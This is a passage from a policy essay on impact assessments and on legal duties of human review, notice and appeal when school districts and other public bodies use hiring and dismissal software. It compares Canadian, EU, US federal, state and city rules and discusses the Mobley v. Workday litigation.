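The weights have odd consequences. A system with maximum scores for decision and impact and zero for everything else would have 60 points, or 36%. That is level II, so a person would not have to make the final decision. A department that consulted nobody but scored full marks on everything else would still get the 15% deduction, because it would have 67 of 77 points, or 87%.

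Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for safeguards it cannot confirm, but on risk questions it can make a product look safer when officials know less about it.

A low level also reduces what other people find out. One assessment in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, done with an earlier version of the tool, covers a system for employment insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. The system looks for claims that officers don't need to recalculate because the result would stay the same. It received level I, which required no notice to claimants and no peer review. Officers do recalculate if a claimant inquires about the file, but a claimant who doesn't know about the system has little reason to inquire.

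### A tool that ranks teaching applicants

The directive does not bind school districts, so applying it to one is only an illustration. Districts can still use the questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, because it is open-source software that other organisations may reuse.

Suppose a district wants software to rank applicants for teaching jobs. The questions answered in this example are real, but the points are invented.

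| Version of the tool | Score | Percentage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The district built the model and can explain it, and staff read every application | 72 | 43% | II |
| A vendor supplies a secret model that is difficult to explain | 79 | 47% | II |
| The district also stops reading applications below a cut-off | 93 | 55% | III |
| The district also earns at least 62 mitigation points | 79 | 47% | II |

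All four versions use personal information, analyse free text and affect people's livelihoods, which accounts for much of the first version's score of 72. The second version scores seven points higher because the algorithm is a trade secret and hard to interpret. If staff had not asked the vendor about these two points, they would have to choose the lowest-scoring answers, and the score would stay at 72.

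The cut-off adds 14 points for impact. Wrongly overlooking an applicant now does more harm, since nobody will read the file and notice the mistake. The mistake is also harder to reverse once someone else has the job. The higher score moves the tool to level III, where a person must make the final decision.

In the last row, the district earns its mitigation points by keeping an audit trail, logging overrides, training staff about automation bias and setting up an appeal process. These are worth doing, but still nobody reads the rejected applications. Even so, the deduction returns the tool to level II and removes the requirement for a human decision. The same can happen to any system with a raw score between about 86 and 100.

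Level III might not help the rejected applicants anyway. A committee would make the appointment, as in Indianapolis, so the district could call the appointment the final decision and comply without anyone reading any application below the cut-off. The assessment protects those applicants only if the district treats each rejection as a decision in its own right.

### European and US federal assessments

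Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, among others, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. Software for screening job applicants is high-risk, so a public school in France that bought the ranking tool would need to do this assessment. The school would describe how and how often it intends to use the tool, whom it could affect, the specific harms it could cause and how people will oversee it. It would also plan how to respond if those harms occur, including how to handle complaints. The assessment does not produce a score. The 2026 amendments also postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for recruitment tools.

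The White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025. It requires an impact assessment when an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. The agency must document the expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible harms, the costs and a schedule for reassessment. Agencies had until April 2026 to put the memorandum's safeguards in place. The memorandum does not bind school districts.

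| | Canada | EU, Article 27 | US memorandum M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who completes it | The department | The body using the system | The agency |
| Who reviews it | Outside experts, from level II up | Nobody has to approve it, but a national regulator receives the results | An independent reviewer within the agency |
| Is it published? | Yes, the final results | A summary, for public authorities | Not necessarily, though agencies publish inventories of their AI uses |
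| Can it block use? | The department must publish it first, and higher levels need more senior approval, but no score forbids a system | The body must complete it before first use, but no finding automatically forbids a system | The agency must stop a non-compliant use unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver |

None of the three procedures gives an outsider a veto. A school board could strengthen its own version by refusing to vote on a contract until it has read the assessment. Trustees are not independent of the district, but they can reject a contract in public.

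### What Canada's published records show

People outside government can check a published assessment if they can find it. Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025, several years after cities such as Amsterdam and Helsinki set up theirs. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register. They counted features such as who used each system, then coded what each description disclosed about data, administrative procedures and human discretion.

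About 86% of the systems were for government employees, and nearly a quarter of the entries did not specify the data. Departments wrote a good deal about efficiency and technical capabilities but rarely explained how they trained staff to interpret the outputs or recognise failures. One border agency tool ranks possible matches to flag high-risk travellers and goods, using 28 banks of personal information. Its entry contains almost no information about how officers review those matches.

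The researchers examined descriptions rather than workplaces, so a department may train its staff well without mentioning it. A register can still mislead the public through what it leaves out. The immigration department processes visa applications with Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that lawyers have criticised for years. No system of that name is in the register, and the department says Chinook is not AI. That distinction may not matter much to someone whose application Chinook summarised. For the same reason, a district register should include ordinary spreadsheets and rules if they help decide who gets a job.

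Das and colleagues also noticed few completed impact assessments in the register. They cite another study that found public assessments for only 4% of 303 automated government tools, or about 12. The 4% figure doesn't measure compliance, because the directive doesn't require assessments for tools that play no part in administrative decisions or for many older tools. To calculate a compliance rate, researchers would need to know how many of the 303 fell under the directive. If each register entry stated whether the directive applied and linked to the assessment, anyone could count the missing ones.

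A published assessment may also give affected people little usable information. Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, studied the system that sorts applications for Canadian visitor visas. They coded the immigration department's assessment and a peer review of the system, then compared them with applicants' discussions on Reddit. They used software to group 3,227 posts from five immigration forums into 42 clusters, and closely read the three clusters, with about 5% of the posts, that dealt specifically with visitor visas.

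The department's assessment put the system at level II and rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". One reason it gave was that the system can approve an applicant's eligibility but cannot refuse anyone. Officers make all refusals and do not see the system's analysis, which should protect them from automation bias. Only nine of the 65 risk questions called for a long answer, and many of the documents behind the department's claims were not public.

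Applicants mostly tried to work out how much money was enough, whether their nationality counted against them and how long they would wait. One had applied for her parents to visit while she was pregnant. Some reported that the official processing time had risen to around 400 days. Das and colleagues argue that the assessment underestimates the harm of waiting, and that automatic approval mainly speeds up cases that were already simple.

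The study's roughly 160 Reddit posts cannot represent all applicants, and people who received a visa quickly have less reason to post. The applicants also could not tell whether the sorting system, an officer or a staff shortage had caused their delay. The study is better evidence that the assessment left applicants' main questions unanswered than that the system harmed them.

A district might copy the approve-only design by letting software select applicants for interviews but never reject them. The design would protect applicants less than it does in the visa system. Approving one visa doesn't necessarily take a place from another applicant, but if a school has eight interview slots and the software fills all eight, it has in effect rejected everyone else. The design works for hiring only if staff reserve some slots for applicants they choose themselves.

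Neither study measured whether an assessment had changed a system, and Canada's publication rules make that difficult. Departments complete the assessment at the start of design and again before production, but only the final results have to be published. If the first assessment led a department to drop a secret algorithm, the published version would show only a system without one, and if the department abandoned the project, there might be nothing to publish. It is therefore hard to tell from the published results whether an assessment improved a system or officials changed their answers but not the system.

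Official reviews have not filled this gap, and no official count appears to exist of systems that departments changed, delayed or cancelled because of an assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) aimed to increase departments' compliance and verify it. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments submit a summary of how each system meets the directive before using it, and that they record complaints and human overrides and use them to correct problems. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability, and gave departments more space to explain impacts.

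### When an organisation assesses itself

The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that Canada's process relies on self-assessment. The officials who answer the questions often want the project to go ahead, and they may have already announced it. They can record an appeal process, an audit trail and a training course, and then proceed. Canada's 15% deduction makes this more tempting because the same answers can lower the project's impact level. A human resources director who has spent a year choosing a ranking tool has a similar incentive.

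Publishing an impact assessment is a partial remedy for false statements in it, because they are riskier when the public can read them. If a district publishes that staff read every application, a rejected applicant or a reporter can ask for the logs. But outsiders can check only specific claims, such as "two people read every application before seeing its score." They can't check "human oversight is in place," because it could describe almost any arrangement.

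Outside review helps if the reviewer examines how people will use the system as well as how it works. Canada requires peer review at level II and above, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. At levels II and III, the Government of Canada (2025) asks for at least one expert. The National Research Council, another federal body, reviewed the visa system. It mainly evaluated the modelling, not how officers made decisions. It praised the documentation and the simple decision-tree model but recommended trying more complex models. The department kept the decision trees because they were easier to explain.

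A district can learn more about daily use from its own staff. A school secretary might point out that applicants often upload their licence as a photograph, which the software cannot read. Canada's questionnaire lists unions among the groups a department might consult. Officials who do not consult the people most affected must explain why, but they can still proceed. Consultation would have more influence if the district had to publish objections along with its replies, and if it asked staff before choosing a vendor.

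Assessments also have to be repeated, because an accurate one can become false when the system or its use changes. Under Canada's scope guide, a department must treat a system as new if it upgrades the system's analytical capabilities, applies it to a different population or uses it for another service. Routine maintenance and retraining that has no significant effect on how the system works don't count. Under this rule, a district that extended its teacher-ranking tool to bus drivers would have to do a new assessment. It would also need a contract requiring the vendor to tell it when the model is replaced, or it wouldn't know that its assessment was out of date.

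I think these remedies answer the objection only if they are used together. If a district publishes an assessment without specific claims, outsiders have nothing to check, and an expert who sees only the model can miss the applications that no one reads. None of the remedies forces a district to abandon a tool it is determined to use, so the district should agree on the conditions for stopping before it becomes attached to the tool.

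### A shorter version for a small district

A two-school district without a human resources department will not answer 106 questions about a ranking tool, but it could answer the nine at the start of this section in a few pages. The principal who wants the tool could write the first draft, and someone with no stake in the tool, perhaps an administrator from a neighbouring district, could question the answers. The board would then publish the assessment with the contract it is voting on.

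Answering the question about alternatives might be enough to decide whether to buy the system. If the district gets 60 applications a year and staff spend ten minutes on each, reading them takes ten hours. A $3,000 annual subscription would cost $300 for every hour saved, even if it saved all ten. The district might do better to pay someone to read the applications.

If the district still wants the tool, it needs a rule for suspending it that staff can apply without debate. For example, each hiring season it could repeat the earlier blind check of 30 randomly chosen rejections, and suspend the tool if two or more of those applicants should have had an interview. If the tool wrongly rejected 1% of the people below the cut-off, this rule would suspend it about 4% of the time. If it wrongly rejected 10%, the rule would suspend it about 82% of the time. The district could require stronger evidence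 before suspending the tool, but it would then be more likely to keep using a bad one.

The short version would have no score, so higher risk would not automatically trigger stricter requirements. Each board would have to judge whether a tool needed more scrutiny, and two districts could reach different conclusions about the same product. The short version would also omit many of Canada's specialist questions, such as whether the system creates barriers for people with disabilities, whether harmless-looking data could stand in for race or sex, and who can access the records. Few small districts have staff who could answer those questions well.

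A state association could research the questions about the product once and share the answers with its members. Each district would still have to describe its own cut-off, its reviewers and how much time those reviewers have.

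## Laws that require human review, notice or appeal

An impact assessment protects applicants and staff only as far as the school board chooses to act on it. To challenge a decision, a rejected applicant or a dismissed teacher needs a right that someone outside the district can enforce. Federal discrimination law covers school districts whether a person or software makes the decision, but no federal employment statute specifically requires them to disclose hiring software or have a person check its output. A few states and cities have begun to require this, and the European Union has gone further.

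### Which laws cover school districts

| Law | Covers public school employers? | Applies from | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Unsettled | 5 July 2023 (start of enforcement) | City's consumer and worker protection department |
| California's civil-rights regulations | Yes | 1 October 2025 | State Civil Rights Department, private lawsuits |
| Illinois's HB 3773 | Yes | 1 January 2026 | State human rights agencies, private lawsuits |
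| Colorado's SB 26-189 | No, according to the state's Department of Law | 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold | Attorney general |
| California's SB 947 | Yes, by name | 1 July 2027 | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Yes, in the EU | 25 May 2018 | Data protection authorities, courts |
| EU AI Act, duties for employment systems | Yes, in the EU | 2 December 2027 | National regulators |

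Press accounts can overstate this coverage. In April 2026, Sparks wrote that New York City, California and Colorado had adopted rules for employers, including school districts. That is correct for California, whose civil-rights law counts the state's political subdivisions as employers. Illinois law also counts its political subdivisions as employers, so HB 3773 applies to districts such as Golf.

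New York City's law is less clear about whether it covers school districts, because it doesn't define "employer" or mention schools. It covers tools that employers use in the city, so the main district it could affect is the city's own. No court appears to have decided whether the city's consumer department can fine the school system.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law a month after Sparks's article. The new Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to "a person doing business in Colorado". For decisions about education, it lets institutions bound by federal student-privacy law rely on any "district complaint or appeal process", which suggests that legislators expected it to cover some districts. But the state's Department of Law said in October 2026 that the Act does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules*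 (2026). The attorney general, who heads that department, is the only official who can enforce the Act's notice and review duties, so a Colorado district is unlikely to face a penalty under them, even if a court might read the Act as covering districts.

Colorado may also have to delay enforcing the Act against private employers. The department adopted its rules on 19 November 2026, but the AI company xAI has sued to block the Act. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days after the adoption of the final rules to ask for an injunction, and that the attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Districts may still find the Act useful, because it defines human review in more detail than the other American laws in the table.

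### Notice

New York City requires employers to notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using a covered tool. Illinois civil-rights law requires employers to give notice when they use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or discharge. Golf's hiring agent probably requires notice because the Illinois law covers recruitment, but the statute refers to notice to "an employee", so the requirement may not extend to applicants.

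Colorado's Act requires two notices. Before the decision, an employer must disclose that it will use the tool, though a prominent link near the application form is enough. If the decision goes against the applicant, the employer has 30 days to describe the tool's role and explain how to ask for more information.

A letter sent after a rejection is more useful to an applicant than a link on a careers page. An applicant who learns from the link that software may score her can do little about it if she needs the job, but the letter gives her a reason to check whether the software read her licence correctly. California's civil-rights regulations require neither notice, so an applicant there may have a good discrimination claim and never discover it.

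### Bias testing

Of these laws, only New York City's requires a bias audit. An independent auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity no more than a year before the employer uses the tool, and the employer must publish a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although anyone who sued could use that ratio as evidence.

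Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of the city's consumer department, which had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, three quarters of the calls never reached the right office. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

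The low number of complaints, two in two years, is weak evidence that employers obey the law, because applicants rarely know what software a company uses. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 published audits and 13 notices. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether its own tool falls under the law's definition, and those that decide it doesn't have no audit or notice to publish.

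California and Illinois rely on liability instead. In California, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim. A district can skip the testing, but it would have to explain why in court if it were sued. Illinois's HB 3773 does not require an audit, but it prohibits AI use that has a discriminatory effect and bars employers from using ZIP codes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. This approach avoids the paperwork of an annual report, but it works only if someone sues.

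### What the reviewer has to do

Colorado's Act defines "meaningful human review" by what the reviewer can do and see. The reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, change or override the decision
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in how to conduct the review
- not default to the system's output
- know enough about the system's purpose, limitations, inputs and main factors to understand the output.

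The Michigan employees who applied the same decision trees as the computer would have failed this test, as would a committee that never sees applications below the cut-off. The hardest item to prove is that a reviewer did not default to the output, because a reviewer who checks each case and agrees with a good system leaves much the same record as one who accepts every output without checking.

California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. The statute's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If an employer relies primarily on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.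 The employer must also tell the employee in a separate written notice that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output.

The statute's weakness is that it lets the reviewer check an output against the data that produced it instead of using personnel files, witness interviews or similar material. Suppose a broken badge reader at a second depot causes attendance software to wrongly flag a bus driver for missing 12 shifts. A reviewer who checks the badge records will find the same 12 missing shifts and confirm the error. A supervisor at that depot could correct it in one phone call, but the statute does not require the reviewer to call.

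A value-added score like Houston's would probably count as an automated decision system under SB 947, whose definition includes statistical models that issue a score. A California district that could not verify such a score might still use a supervisor's rating to corroborate a dismissal. The rating would corroborate very little if supervisors had to match their ratings to the scores, as Houston's teachers alleged theirs did.

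Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the company that builds a high-risk AI system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the school or other employer that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and tell staff and their representatives before using it on them. It must tell applicants that the system is helping to make decisions about them.

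These duties cover software that screens applicants, evaluates staff or informs promotions and dismissals. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them by 16 months. Article 14 does not set a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an employer could train its reviewers properly and still give each of them two hours to review 400 files. The article also relies on reviewers being aware of automation bias, which is optimistic because the experimental evidence for general training is weak.

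### When the duty begins

Employers have some control over whether a law applies to a tool, because coverage can depend on how they use its output. New York City's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Suppose a district ranks applicants with a formula that gives 40% of the weight to a software score, 40% to a principal's rating and 20% to references. The software does not outweigh every other criterion, so the law seems not to cover it, but it can still decide almost every comparison between applicants. If the software scores run from 20 to 95, while nearly all the principal's ratings fall between 80 and 85 and the reference scores between 80 and 90, the software can move an applicant's total by 30 points, and the principal and the references by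 two points each.

If a law applies only when software "substantially" decides, an employer can also have a clerk approve each recommendation, which may be enough to argue that a person decided. California's separate privacy rules address this problem. According to Mondaq's *California Leads The Way In Consumer-Facing AI Regulation*, they apply to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, and a person's involvement counts only if that person understands the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A clerk who simply approves every recommendation would not meet that standard. The rules bind only for-profit businesses, so districts don't have to follow them.

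The argument for a narrow trigger is that it concentrates effort where software has the most power. It also rewards employers that introduce real review by exempting them from the other duties. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that Newsom vetoed a broader version of SB 947 in 2025, complaining that it imposed notification requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". That bill would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotions, and required notice before most uses, according to *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (National Law Review, 2026). If a small district had to send a notice for every list that software sorted, people would soon stop reading the notices.

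A law that applies too broadly can cover ordinary spreadsheets. SB 947 exempts calculators, databases and datasets but does not mention spreadsheets. If a supervisor's spreadsheet adds up late arrivals and gives each driver a reliability score, a lawyer could argue that it is "data analytics" that issues a score. Colorado's Act avoids this problem by exempting spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning. California's civil-rights regulations exempt spreadsheet software only if it does not itself make a decision about a job.

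The case for including simple tools is that they can do serious harm. Robodebt's central error was a division any spreadsheet could have done. People outside an employer also can't see how much weight a score carried, so they would struggle to invoke a law that depends on that weight. They have a much better chance of showing that the employer used a score at all.

A third approach is to presume that software influenced a decision and let the employer prove otherwise. Colorado's Act applies when software "materially influences" a decision, and in August 2026 the attorney general's office asked for comments on two competing standards for deciding when it does. The standard with the lower threshold would have presumed material influence whenever the software's output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output or received data screened by it, and the result was consistent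 with it. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026), an employer could have rebutted the presumption by showing that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. The invented log in which Ortiz wrote "interview" a minute before he saw the score is that kind of evidence. National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026) reported that the October draft chose a standard closer to the one in California's privacy rules but included a rebuttable presumption.

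Putting the burden of proof on the employer is fair because the employer holds the logs. SB 947 is meant to do this, but its wording is inconsistent. Once someone shows that an employer used a system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules. Elsewhere the statute uses the word "termination". "Deactivation" usually means cutting a gig worker off from an app, so an employer might argue that the burden does not shift when it dismisses a teacher. The statute also leaves "primarily relies" undefined, and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) predicts that employers and workers will fight over the phrase in court.

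### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions based on explicit consent, necessary for a contract or authorised by legislation. When the basis is consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

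The word "solely" seems to let an organization avoid the rule by adding a nominal reviewer. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a woman whom a lender had refused a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case.

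The judges worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA could then avoid Article 22 because it did not lend, and the borrower would have to seek an explanation from a lender that did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Houston's teachers were in a similar position, because the district acted on their scores while a company kept the method secret.

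The ruling concerned credit, but recruitment is a natural area to apply it to next. If a school in Germany bought scores from a vendor and rarely interviewed anyone who scored below 70, an applicant could argue that the vendor's score had decided her case. How often the school overrode the scores would be relevant but not conclusive evidence.

The AI Act closes part of the same gap in another way. A company can argue that a listed system is not high-risk if it does only preparatory work and does not materially influence the outcome. But this exception does not apply to systems that profile people, and software that ranks applicants on their work history generally does.

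### Explanations and appeals

Colorado's Act gives an unsuccessful applicant the right to correct inaccurate facts, but not opinions, predictions or scores. For example, an applicant whose chemistry licence the software missed could not demand that her score be raised from 58 to 83, but she could have the licence added to her record and then ask a person to reconsider.

The employer has to offer that reconsideration only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The final rules list factors to consider, including the possible harm to the applicant, the cost of review and whether qualified staff are available, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). An employer that refuses must support its refusal with specific evidence. The Act does not require the employer to keep the post open in the meantime, so a teaching job may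 already be filled if the first letter arrives 30 days after the decision.

SB 947 gives a dismissed employee a description of her own data but no right to appeal. The description would help the bus driver, who could see the 12 missing shifts and explain them. It would help much less with a score that depends on everyone else's results, as Houston's did. Permanent teachers often have stronger protection under other laws, such as the due-process right to challenge a dismissal. The Houston judge allowed a claim based on that right to proceed toward trial.

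In New York City, the notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the city's rules do not require the employer to provide one. Illinois has no special appeal for AI decisions, so an applicant would file an ordinary discrimination complaint with the state.

Europeans have broader rights to an explanation. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people have a right to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, and that handing over a formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator can examine the material and decide what the person may see. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision. Italian courts had adopted similar principles for teachers in 2019.

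Union contracts can create rights that statutes don't. Sparks reports that new contracts for teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, and Ithaca, New York, limit how districts may use AI to replace or evaluate teachers, though neither covers hiring. A teacher can usually enforce such a clause through a grievance, which is cheaper than a lawsuit. Unions can also waive statutory rights. SB 947 does not apply to workers whose collective agreement explicitly waives it, sets out their working conditions and protects them from algorithmic management.

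### *Mobley v. Workday*

In 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued Workday after employers that used its software had rejected him 80 to 100 times. The case may settle who is liable for biased screening. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination and ruled that Workday was not an employment agency. But she let him argue that Workday was liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly had it do part of the work of rejecting applicants.

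In May 2025, the judge preliminarily certified a group claim for age discrimination so that other applicants could join. The claim was open to people who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were at least 40 at the time, according to Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a notice from the plaintiffs' lawyers. More than 15,000 people joined.

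Most of the case survived another challenge in June 2026. Judge Lin allowed claims under California's civil-rights law even from people who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere, because they alleged that Workday designed and ran the screening from California. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026) stresses that this was not a ruling on the merits. According to ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*, Lin also kept a claim that the software penalises gaps in employment, which could disadvantage people with disabilities or illnesses, and dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

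The parties still dispute whether the applicants can sue together. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed certification of classes covering race, sex, age and disability, and asked the judge to break up the age group. Workday argues that the plaintiffs are challenging three features, built by two companies and trained on different data, which each customer switches on and configures for itself (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the members of the age group. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, according to Mills (*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). If Workday wins, each applicant would have to sue alone, and few lawyers would take a case over one unsuccessful application.

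The plaintiffs have not yet proved that any feature disadvantaged a protected group, or that Workday is legally responsible if it did. Workday denies the claims and told ITPro that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process".

That defence is relevant to any district that rents screening software. If the vendor says the customer decided and the district says it followed the vendor's score, the applicant's lawyer will ask for the log. A victory for Mobley could make vendors share liability, but districts would still be liable for their part. Colorado's Act divides fault between a developer and an employer by their role in the discrimination, and voids contract clauses that make one pay for the other's share. Where no such law applies, a district has to negotiate the division of liability before it signs a contract.

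### Budgets and purchases

Nobody has a comparable right to human review of a budget. The Supreme Court explained why in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), after Colorado had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. When a decision affects a large number of people in the same way, the Constitution does not entitle each of them to a hearing, and they have to rely on their power over the officials who made it. That reasoning applies to a revenue forecast that affects every school in the district, but not to the dismissal of an individual teacher.

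| Decision | Who can usually challenge it | Main route | What they may get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting an applicant | The applicant | Discrimination complaint or lawsuit | Compensation, occasionally a job |
| Dismissing an employee | The employee or union | Hearing, grievance or lawsuit | Reinstatement or back pay |
| Adopting a budget | Residents and staff | Public meeting, records request, election | A different vote |
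| Awarding a contract | A losing bidder | Bid protest | A new evaluation or new bids |
| Spending the money | An auditor or inspector general | Audit | Repayment or changed procedures |

Open-meetings laws require boards to deliberate and vote in public, with narrow exceptions. In Texas, a court can void a board action that violates the state's open-meetings law. But these laws don't require the figures a board relies on to be accurate, so a board can comply while voting on a badly wrong enrolment forecast. Residents can ask how the finance office produced the forecast, but the board may choose not to answer.

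Bid protests are closer to an individual right, though they belong to vendors. In Florida, a losing bidder must give notice of a protest within 72 hours after the district posts its decision, then file the formal petition within ten days. If software misread a vendor's $500,000 bid as $5 million, the vendor would have a strong case if it noticed the error in time. It is much more likely to notice if the district publishes the price it used for each bidder along with the award.

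Parents and taxpayers generally can't file a bid protest, and a losing vendor has no reason to complain that the winning product discriminates if its own does too. The remaining check is auditors, who can demand records that residents never see but usually begin their review after the district has spent the money.
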